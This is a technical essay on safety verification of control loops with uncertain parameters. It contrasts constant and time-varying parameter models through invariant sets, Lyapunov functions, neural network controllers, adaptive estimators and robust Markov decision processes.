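A reachable set computed for ten seconds gives a guarantee for only those ten seconds. To get a guarantee without a time limit, the analyst can look for an invariant set, which is a set of states that no run leaves once it is inside. If an invariant set contains all the start states and no forbidden state, the system is safe forever. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) uses the term "barrier certificate" for a function that defines such a set, for instance as all states where the function is at least zero.

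The two parameter models lead to different invariant sets. In the overcorrecting loop with a freely varying w, the smallest symmetric invariant interval is from −5d to 5d, since 0.8 × 5d + d = 5d. If w is constant, the analyst can instead use the set of all pairs (x, w) in which x lies between 0 and w. For a positive w, the next state −0.8x + w lies between 0.2w and w, so the pair stays in the set. The state therefore stays between −d and d.

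However, the interval from −d to d is not invariant by itself, because w = d takes the state −d to 1.8d. The proof for constant w works only because its set excludes that combination of state and parameter. The same issue arises when an analyst stops a reachability run because the latest set lies inside an earlier one. Comparing the sets of states is enough if the parameter varies freely, but if it is constant and handled by state augmentation, the comparison has to include p.

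### One function for every parameter value

A Lyapunov function V proves both that a loop stays safe and that it settles. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. The states with V below some level form an invariant set, because leaving the set would require V to rise. If V also falls fast enough to approach zero, every run that starts in the set converges to the target. Control engineers call such a set a region of attraction.

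If a single function V(x) decreases along the loop's trajectories for every p in P, the loop is stable no matter how p varies within P. V decreases under whichever value of p is acting at each moment, and a jump in p does not change V because V depends only on the state. Such a V is called a common Lyapunov function, and if it is quadratic, the resulting property is called quadratic stability.

The oscillator with 5 percent damping and stiffness k has the equation x″ = −kx − 0.1x′. With v for the velocity, the function

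V(x, v) = x² + 0.1xv + v²

falls for every k within just under 10 percent of 1. No quadratic function covers a wider range centred on 1. Between 10 and 15.7 percent the loop still tolerates arbitrary switching, but proving it takes a function with a more complicated shape. Above 15.7 percent, where switching can make the swings grow, no common function of any shape exists, because it would prove that they die out.

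### A family of functions

Every constant positive stiffness nevertheless has a Lyapunov function of its own. For the oscillator,

V(x, v, k) = kx² + 0.1xv + v²

falls at exactly 10 percent of its current value per second, whatever the constant k. Since k can be any positive number, this family proves stability for a far larger range than the common function does.

It does not cover a stiffness that jumps. If k jumps from 0.7 to 1.3 while the mass is at a turning point, V nearly doubles although the state has not changed. A jump back down at the centre, where x = 0, does not undo the increase.

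Gahinet, Apkarian and Chilali (1996), in *Affine parameter-dependent Lyapunov functions and real parametric uncertainty*, introduced tests that replace a fixed quadratic function with one that depends on the uncertain parameters. The new function is affine in the parameters, meaning a constant plus a multiple of each parameter, like kx² in the oscillator's function. They acknowledge that this form makes the tests somewhat conservative.

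### How much drift the family tolerates

When p changes continuously, the rate of change of V has two parts:

dV/dt = (∂V/∂x)·f(x, p) + (∂V/∂p)·(dp/dt)

The first part is the fall for a constant p. The second comes from the drift, and the fall has to outweigh it. For the oscillator this becomes

dV/dt = −0.1V + x²·(dk/dt)

For a given V, x² is at most V/(k − 0.0025). If the stiffness k stays between 0.7 and 1.3, V therefore falls as long as k rises by less than 0.07 per second. At that rate, k would take 8.6 seconds to rise from 0.7 to 1.3, while a quarter of a swing takes about 1.6 seconds.

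A better choice of family allows faster drift. Rising stiffness can increase V, but falling stiffness cannot. Dividing V by √(k − 0.0025) gives a function that rises and falls in stiffness can increase equally, which doubles the permitted rate to 0.14 per second. The true limit is probably near 0.3, judging from the threshold for a stiffness that varies as a sine wave. A failed test at 0.1 with the first family would therefore be due to the choice of function, not a danger in the loop.

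*The impact of high frequency-based stability on the onset of action potentials* (2024), a paper about nerve cells, gives a general recipe for such a threshold. If V = xᵀP(α)x for a parameter α, the permitted rate of change of α is one divided by the largest norm of dP/dα. For the oscillator, this gives 0.097 when P is chosen so that V falls at the rate x² + v² for every constant stiffness. *Further Results on Lyapunov Functions for Slowly Time-Varying Systems* constructs Lyapunov functions even for some systems that are not stable at every frozen parameter value.

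The same family also handles rare jumps. Each upward jump from 0.7 to 1.3 multiplies V by at most 1.86, downward jumps never increase it, and V shrinks by a factor of exp(−0.1t) over t seconds without a jump. Upward and downward jumps alternate, so there are two waiting periods for each upward jump, and the swings die out if jumps are more than 3.1 seconds (about half a swing) apart.

In *Stability analysis of LPV systems with piecewise differentiable parameters*, V may also depend on the clock. V must decrease between jumps and must not increase at a jump. The paper proves that as the minimum time between jumps shrinks to zero, its conditions reduce to a single quadratic function for all parameter values. As that time grows without limit, they reduce to a family of quadratic functions, one for each parameter value, with a bound on the parameters' rate of change.

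In discrete time, the condition compares V(x(k+1), p(k+1)) with V(x(k), p(k)). Cox and colleagues point out that this makes the test cubic in the parameters, while the continuous-time test is quadratic, so methods for one do not carry over directly to the other. They tried their test on a mass with an uncertain spring and damper, sampled every 0.05 seconds. When the stiffness could change quickly, the range they could certify shrank to the range for a common quadratic function. How fast the damping coefficient could change made almost no difference. This is physically plausible because a damper only removes energy, however its strength varies.

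### Filters that work only for constants

Control theorists also separate the two models with integral quadratic constraints (IQCs). An IQC is an inequality on a quadratic function of the signals entering and leaving an uncertain component, summed over time. The analyst then shows that the closed loop is stable for any component that satisfies this inequality.

A constant gain satisfies more of these inequalities than a varying one. Delaying a signal u by one step and then multiplying it by p gives p(k)u(k−1), while multiplying first gives p(k−1)u(k−1). The two are equal if p is constant, and the order also makes no difference for any other linear time-invariant filter. An analyst can therefore filter the signals before applying the inequality, and choose the filter that gives the tightest test, but only if p is constant.

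The difference between the two results is (p(k) − p(k−1))·u(k−1), so it is small when p changes slowly. *Robust Stability Analysis for Structured Uncertainties with Bounded Variation Rates* (Köroğlu and Scherer, 2005) extends this observation to general filters and adds a corresponding penalty to the test. The analyst can repeat the test with different rates to estimate how fast the uncertain component may vary before the proof fails.

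Their review of earlier results describes a different exact test for each of three cases. For unknown components that stay fixed, the structured singular value gives an exact test under minor technical assumptions, but it is so hard to compute that engineers use bounds instead. For certain components that vary arbitrarily, an easier test with constant scaling factors is exact. For components that vary arbitrarily slowly, the exact test needs scaling factors that depend on frequency. Many of these components have their own dynamics, so the exactness results do not automatically apply to a single unknown number such as a mass.

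*Robust peak-to-peak gain analysis using integral quadratic constraints* (2022) likewise defines one class for parameters that stay fixed and another for parameters that take a new value at each step. It uses these classes to bound the largest output peak that a bounded disturbance can cause. Balakrishnan and Boyd computed the same quantity for a known linear system.

### Zhang and Xu's certificate for neural loops

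Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, apply a common quadratic function V to a system with a neural network controller. The plant is x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), where the analyst knows only an interval for each entry of A and B. A feedforward network computes u and outputs zero at the target. They bound each neuron's response between two straight lines over a limited range of inputs. This turns the search for V into linear matrix inequalities, which standard optimisation software can solve. A solution gives an ellipsoid of initial states from which every run converges to the target.

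In the March 2025 version, Zhang and Xu state the problem and define the region of attraction for matrices A and B that are unknown but constant throughout a run. However, their proof shows that the same V decreases at every step for every A and B in the intervals, so it also covers matrices that change from step to step, though the theorem does not claim this.

Because the stronger guarantee covers switching between matrices, the method cannot certify a loop that is stable for every constant matrix but unstable under switching, even if the real matrices never change. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes within a control period.

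The inequality is linear in A and B, so it is enough to check the matrices in which every entry is at one end of its interval. A plant with n states and m inputs can have up to 2^(n(n+m)) such corner cases. Zhang and Xu therefore derive three relaxed tests that avoid listing them, and prove that whenever one of the three succeeds, so do the other two. They compared the tests on a row of carts connected by springs and dampers, each cart adding two states:

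| Carts | Time, all corners | Time, fastest relaxed test | Volume of region, all corners | Volume of region, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
| 4 | unfinished after 3 hours | 0.320 s | none | 22,473 |

The relaxed test finds a region less than 1 percent smaller in a small fraction of the time. The carts are less useful for comparing constant and varying parameters. Their spring and damping coefficients lie within 5 percent of 1 and 0.1, the middle values of the oscillator above, and for stiffness errors of this size that oscillator has a common function even without a network. An experiment with stiffness errors of 20 percent would be a much stronger test of the difference between the models.

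Their other example is a pendulum whose length lies between 0.49 and 0.51 metres, controlled by a network with two layers of 32 neurons. The certified region has an area of 1.561 with all corners and 1.560 with the relaxed tests, and it shrinks as the uncertainty in the length grows. Some of the shrinkage comes from parameter combinations that no real pendulum has, because the interval matrices let the gravity, friction and input terms vary independently. The proof does not cover a pendulum whose length changes during the run, because the equation of motion would then need an extra term, as it does for a satellite with changing inertia.

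*Delay-Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) also allows interval matrices, and it adds delays to the model. It relies on a sign pattern like that of monotone loops to reduce the certificate to linear conditions, which take less computation to check than matrix inequalities.

### Learned functions

A neural network can also represent V. Training produces a candidate, and a separate program must then prove that the candidate decreases everywhere in the region. According to *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), most work that trains the controller and V together has dealt with continuous time. A continuous-time proof doesn't automatically apply to a controller that holds its output between updates.

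Most of the certificates that include uncertainty use one V(x), so they cover arbitrary variation. Junnarkar and colleagues studied a pendulum with a torque error that can change at every step. Training V alone enlarged their certified area from 6.0 to 7.1, and training V and the controller together raised it to 8.1. *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability* certifies a class of controllers, each consisting of a fixed linear part plus a network with a limit on how fast its output can change with the state. Any network within that limit is safe for every parameter signal in the known set, so engineers can retrain it within the limit without a new stability proof.

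*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) treats additive disturbances whose bound depends on the state. Such a bound suits an uncertain mass or gain, because its effect shrinks as the forces do. According to the paper, requiring the Lyapunov function V to decrease under every allowed disturbance makes training and verification considerably harder.

*Neural-NPV Control* learns a family of functions V(x, θ), assuming a bound on dθ/dt. Its controller measures the parameter θ and uses it as an input. Because the drift term is linear in dθ/dt, training only has to check the extreme rates. Training gets new examples by searching for states where V fails to decrease, and its first stage stops once the failure rate is below 1 percent and the set of examples has stopped growing. The paper evaluates the result empirically, which supports it but does not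 prove it for all states.

To guarantee convergence, a proof would also have to show that V falls at every pair of state x and parameter θ with V(x, θ) at most a level ρ. The paper refines V on a smaller set, the states where V(x, θ) ≤ ρ for every θ, and a run can leave that set while V falls. In the oscillator with k between 0.7 and 1.3 and ρ = 1, the smaller set extends 0.88 metres from the centre. A run that starts at the centre with a speed of 1 metre per second is inside the set, but at a constant stiffness of 0.7 it swings out to 1.09 metres.

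## Controllers that infer the parameter from past measurements

The controller in *Neural-NPV Control* measures its varying parameter directly. A controller with memory can instead estimate a parameter such as mass or friction from the machine's recent motion. This helps only if the parameter's past values help predict its next one. For these controllers, the choice between a constant and a varying parameter therefore changes the size of the reachable set and can also determine whether estimation helps or does harm.

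### A controller that stores one number

Consider the plant

x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) + w(k)

where the target is zero and the disturbance w is at most d in size. A controller without memory can use u = −x. This cancels the current error, so the next state is simply w(k). The state can be up to d from the target, whether w is constant or varies.

A controller with memory can also work out the last disturbance. After measuring x(k), it computes

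e(k) = x(k) − x(k−1) − u(k−1)

which equals w(k−1). If it subtracts this estimate too, the rule is u = −x − e and the next state is

x(k+1) = w(k) − w(k−1)

The first step has no earlier measurement, so e is zero and the state can still move by d. The table gives the largest distance from the target after the first step, including for a compromise controller that subtracts half the estimate.

| Rule | Constant w | Varying w |
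|---|---|---|
| u = −x | d | d |
| u = −x − e/2 | 0.5d | 1.5d |
| u = −x − e | 0 | 2d |

The full estimator has no error when the disturbance is constant, but it is the worst of the three when the disturbance varies. However, if w can change by at most r per step, the estimator's error is at most r, so it does better than the memoryless rule when r is below d.

No controller can guarantee that the next state will be closer than d to zero if w varies freely, however many past measurements it stores. For any input u(k), the sum x(k) + u(k) is some number c, and the next state can be c + d or c − d. At least one of these is d or more from zero.

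The estimator is also more sensitive to sensor error. If each reading of x can be wrong by up to b, this adds at most b to the error under the memoryless rule and at most 3b under the estimator, because the reading enters the command both directly and through e. Averaging the last N estimates reduces the 3b to (1 + 2/N)b. Averaging does not reduce the worst case of 2d, since w can stay at −d for N steps and then jump to d. After such a jump, the averaging controller needs N more steps to return to zero, while the original estimator needs one.

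### The memory as part of the state

The estimator can update its stored number with e(k+1) = x(k+1) + e(k). A recurrent network, which feeds part of its output back to itself as memory, can implement this rule. Analysing the loop for a constant w requires a reachable set of triples (x, e, w), where x is the plant state, e is the memory and w is the parameter.

Let w = dε, with the same symbol ε for the whole run. The triple is (dε, dε, dε) after the first step and (0, dε, dε) after every later step. If w varies, each step needs a new symbol, so x(2) is d(ε₁ − ε₀) and its bound is 2d.

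Suppose a tool replaces the triple with a box once per period. If it does so just after the memory update, it loses only the fact that w is constant, and the bound is again 2d. If it does so between the plant's step and the memory update, x(k+1) and e(k) become independent, and their sum no longer reduces to w. The bound then doubles at every step (d, 2d, 4d, 8d), although neither a constant nor a time-varying disturbance can move the real state past 2d. The box contains memories that do not match the motion, such as a stored push to the left just after a push to the right.

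A simpler method leaves out the estimator and lets its error take any value within a bound at each step. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) does this for state estimates, modelling each as the true state plus a bounded error. It notes that wide enough bounds always cover the real errors but make the analysis more conservative. For the disturbance estimate, a fixed bound has to cover the initial error, which can be as large as d. The computed bound on the state is then sound, but it stays at d for the whole run because the analysis ignores the controller's learning. With a constant w, the real state is zero from the second step on.

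*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes the estimator in the analysis. The set contains the estimate and its covariance, a matrix that describes how uncertain the estimate is. Three estimated quantities add nine dimensions, three for the estimates and six for the covariance. An adversary chooses how far each measurement departs from the filter's prediction, within a bound that depends on the current covariance. In simulation, this method nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred when the safety controller treated the estimate as the true state. The guarantee holds with a chosen probability at each instant, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds with the same probability over the whole run.

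The filter itself also contains a choice between the two parameter models. For a single quantity that the sensor measures directly, the covariance Σ in their Kalman filter follows

dΣ/dt = Q − Σ²/R

where R describes the sensor noise and Q the drift of the quantity. If the designer assumes a constant and sets Q to zero, Σ falls roughly as R/t, and the weight of new measurements falls as 1/t. If the quantity then jumps after 100 seconds, the filter needs another 100 seconds to correct half the error. With a positive Q, Σ settles at √(QR) and the filter keeps responding.

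### Reachable sets for recurrent networks

The memory equation of a trained recurrent network cannot be simplified by hand as it was in the example. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets for loops in which recurrent ReLU networks represent both the controller and the plant. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which extend zonotopes with binary symbols (−1 or 1) and linear equations that the symbols must satisfy. Each neuron whose input can have either sign needs one binary symbol. When the algorithm combines a layer's stored values with its new input, it keeps the equations they share, so both come from the same start state. This excludes the mismatched pairs that a box would contain.

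The example has two carts joined by springs and dampers. The plant network, which imitates the carts, has 4 memory units, and the controller has 8. By the fifth 0.1-second step, nine neurons could have inputs of either sign, so nine binary symbols gave the exact set. With only two symbols, the algorithm returned a larger set containing the exact one. The carts' coefficients were fixed, so the example does not test a controller that adapts to an unknown mass. The sets are also exact only for the plant network, not for the carts themselves.

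Exact answers require a lot of computation for larger networks. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that measuring how many of a policy's possible memories lead to an undesired action is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They also argue that interval bounds on the memory cause false alarms, because the intervals include memories that no real history produces. They instead train a classifier on memories from actual runs and estimate the share of undesired actions by sampling, with a chosen error and confidence level.

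That estimate depends on the runs the classifier was trained on. If the mass was constant in all of them, the classifier may reject as impossible a memory state produced by a change in mass during a run, and the estimate will then leave out the dangerous case.

### Policies trained on constant dynamics

Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, trained a recurrent network with only 2,084 weights and biases to fly many different quadrotors. They sampled 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate controller for each, and then trained the recurrent network to imitate all 1,000 controllers without receiving the quadrotor's parameters as input. The mass, motor delays and other parameters stayed constant during each training run. The recurrent network flew ten real quadrotors weighing 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms.

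The network's memory contained an estimate of the dynamics. A linear formula applied to the memory predicted the thrust-to-weight ratio of simulated quadrotors with an R² of 0.949, although the network was not trained to predict this ratio. The estimate depends on good sensors. In simulation, delaying the velocity signal by 10 to 30 milliseconds made the quadrotors oscillate vertically. Eschmann and colleagues suspect that the network infers the dynamics from changes in velocity.

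Despite its training, the network coped with some changes in flight. When the researchers rested a tool on a flying quadrotor, it adapted quickly and returned to its target height. *MAVEN* (2026) reports a similar test in which a single policy flew the same track at 330, 440 and 550 grams. The quadrotor did not land between flights, and the experimenters attached magnets while it hovered.

These tests are good evidence that such policies adapt to a new mass that then stays constant for a while, but much weaker evidence that they adapt to a mass that varies freely. An estimator does worst when the parameter changes again as soon as the estimate has caught up, and attaching a magnet between flights does not test this case.

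Theory for classical adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters by fixed formulas, also treats constant and time-varying unknowns differently. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) calls the constant parameter an idealization. If the parameter varies, robust versions of these controllers keep the signals bounded, with errors proportional to the variation, much like the error w(k) − w(k−1) in the example. For quadrotors carrying a load on cables, *Online Identification using Adaptive Laws and Neural Networks* (2025) proves that the errors converge to zero if the load's mass and inertia are known and the disturbances are constant. If the mass and inertia are unknown and the disturbances vary with time, it proves only practical stability, in which the errors become small but need not vanish.

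### Static and dynamic uncertainty in decision processes

Reinforcement learning researchers study the same choice with Markov decision processes, models in which each action earns a reward and determines the probability of each possible next state. In a robust Markov decision process, these probabilities can take any values within a known set, and an imaginary opponent called nature picks the worst ones. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two rules for nature. Under static uncertainty, nature must repeat its choice whenever the same state and action recur, while under dynamic uncertainty it may choose again each time.

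They cite a theorem by Iyengar that both rules give the same worst-case reward if the policy has no memory and the uncertainty is rectangular, which means that nature's choice for one state and action does not restrict its choice for another.

The theorem does not apply to the cart of unknown mass, whose two reachable sets differ even though its network has no memory. The cart's uncertainty is not rectangular, because one mass applies in every state. Under rectangular static uncertainty, the cart could have one fixed mass at the start of the track and another a metre further on. It could then reach 2.5 metres, as it does under the time-varying model. The theorem suits quantities that depend on position, such as road friction.

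If the policy has memory, the equivalence can fail even for rectangular uncertainty. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) studies processes in which the policy cannot see the full state and so generally needs memory. It illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a delivery drone, which drifts with an unknown but fixed probability because of a dented blade, while wind makes that probability change. In a small abstract example, the best guaranteed reward is 66⅔ if the unknown probabilities are fixed and 65½ if they may change. This difference of less than 2 percent proves that the two models are not equivalent.

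*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson, 2024) argues that many applications call for the static model. But the best policy under that model may depend on history, and finding it is NP-hard. The paper considers only memoryless policies, for which the static and dynamic problems coincide when the uncertainty is rectangular. This restriction makes the problem easier but excludes every policy that infers the parameter from past measurements.

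### Ruling out parameter values during the run

A controller can also store a set of possible parameter values. *Adaptive Robust Control Under Model Uncertainty* (2017) notes that classical robust control keeps the original set throughout the run. Adaptive versions narrow the set as data arrive. In set-membership identification, described for example in *Adaptive robust predictive control with sample-based persistent excitation* (2022), the controller finds the values consistent with the latest measurement under some allowed disturbance, then intersects them with the previous set.

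The cart's mass is between 1 and 2 kg, so p, one divided by the mass, lies between 0.5 and 1. Wind can change the cart's velocity by up to 0.2 metres per second in each second. If pushing with 2 newtons for one second raises the velocity by 1.5 metres per second, 2p must lie between 1.3 and 1.7, and p between 0.65 and 0.85. If braking with 2 newtons for the next second lowers the velocity by 1.7 metres per second, p must lie between 0.75 and 0.95. Because p is constant, it must satisfy both conditions, so it lies between 0.75 and 0.85, and the mass between 1.18 and 1.33 kg.

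If the parameter is constant, this set of remaining parameter values can only shrink. A controller that plans ahead must satisfy its constraints for every value in the set. *Robust MPC for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2025) explains that a smaller set therefore allows a tighter tube, the enclosure around the planned path. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) proves that its controller's guarantees still hold however the set shrinks, provided each new set is closed and convex, lies inside the previous one, and contains the true constant value.

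*Robust adaptive MPC using control contraction metrics* (2022) notes that the set need not shrink to a single point. For example, the motion of a cart coasting without any force gives no information about its mass. Wind can also keep a wrong value in the set. A forward push of 2 newtons rules out a value of p that is 0.05 too high only if the wind slows the cart by more than 0.1 metres per second. If all wind effects in the range are equally likely, this happens a quarter of the time, so the wrong value remains after ten pushes with a probability of 5.6 percent. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) derives a general bound of this kind for inputs that vary enough.

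If p can change arbitrarily, the measurements constrain only its past values, and the next value can again be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Intersecting the sets is then unsound. Suppose p drops from 0.8 to 0.7 after the controller has narrowed the interval to between 0.75 and 0.85. At the next forward push of 2 newtons, the controller can detect the change from an empty intersection only if the wind slows the cart by more than 0.1 metres per second. In the other three quarters of cases, it gets a plausible interval that does not contain the true value.

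When the parameter's rate of change is bounded, old measurements gradually become less informative. *Adaptive model predictive control for constrained, linear time varying systems* (2017) uses each past measurement to bound the parameter's present value. If p changes by at most 0.02 per second, the interval from 0.75 to 0.85 widens by 0.02 on each side every second. After 12.5 seconds without useful measurements, it covers the whole original range again.

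### Precomputed safe sets for every parameter value

Computing a new reachable set after each parameter update may take too long during a run. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal, 2022) therefore uses state augmentation to compute the unsafe states for all parameter values in advance. It trains a neural network that takes the state, time and parameter as inputs and returns a safety margin. Because the network only approximates this margin, the result is not a proof of safety.

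In the first test, one vehicle must avoid another that pursues it at the same speed. The evader can normally turn at up to 5 radians per second, but a fault halves this limit partway through the run. Training took an hour and a quarter and covered the whole range of turn-rate limits. With the updated margin, the evader began avoiding the pursuer as soon as the fault occurred and narrowly escaped, whereas with the margin for the normal limit it reacted too late and collided.

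The evader also escaped by luck, because the fault cleared in time. Each precomputed set assumes that the limit stays constant from then on, and when the fault occurred, the evader was already in the unsafe set for the lower limit. An evader that stays outside that set from the start does not depend on the fault clearing. Turning rates up to 2.5 radians per second remain available under every higher limit, so an exact set for 2.5 would cover any variation between 2.5 and 5. However, the evader would have to avoid a larger region, even while the steering works normally.
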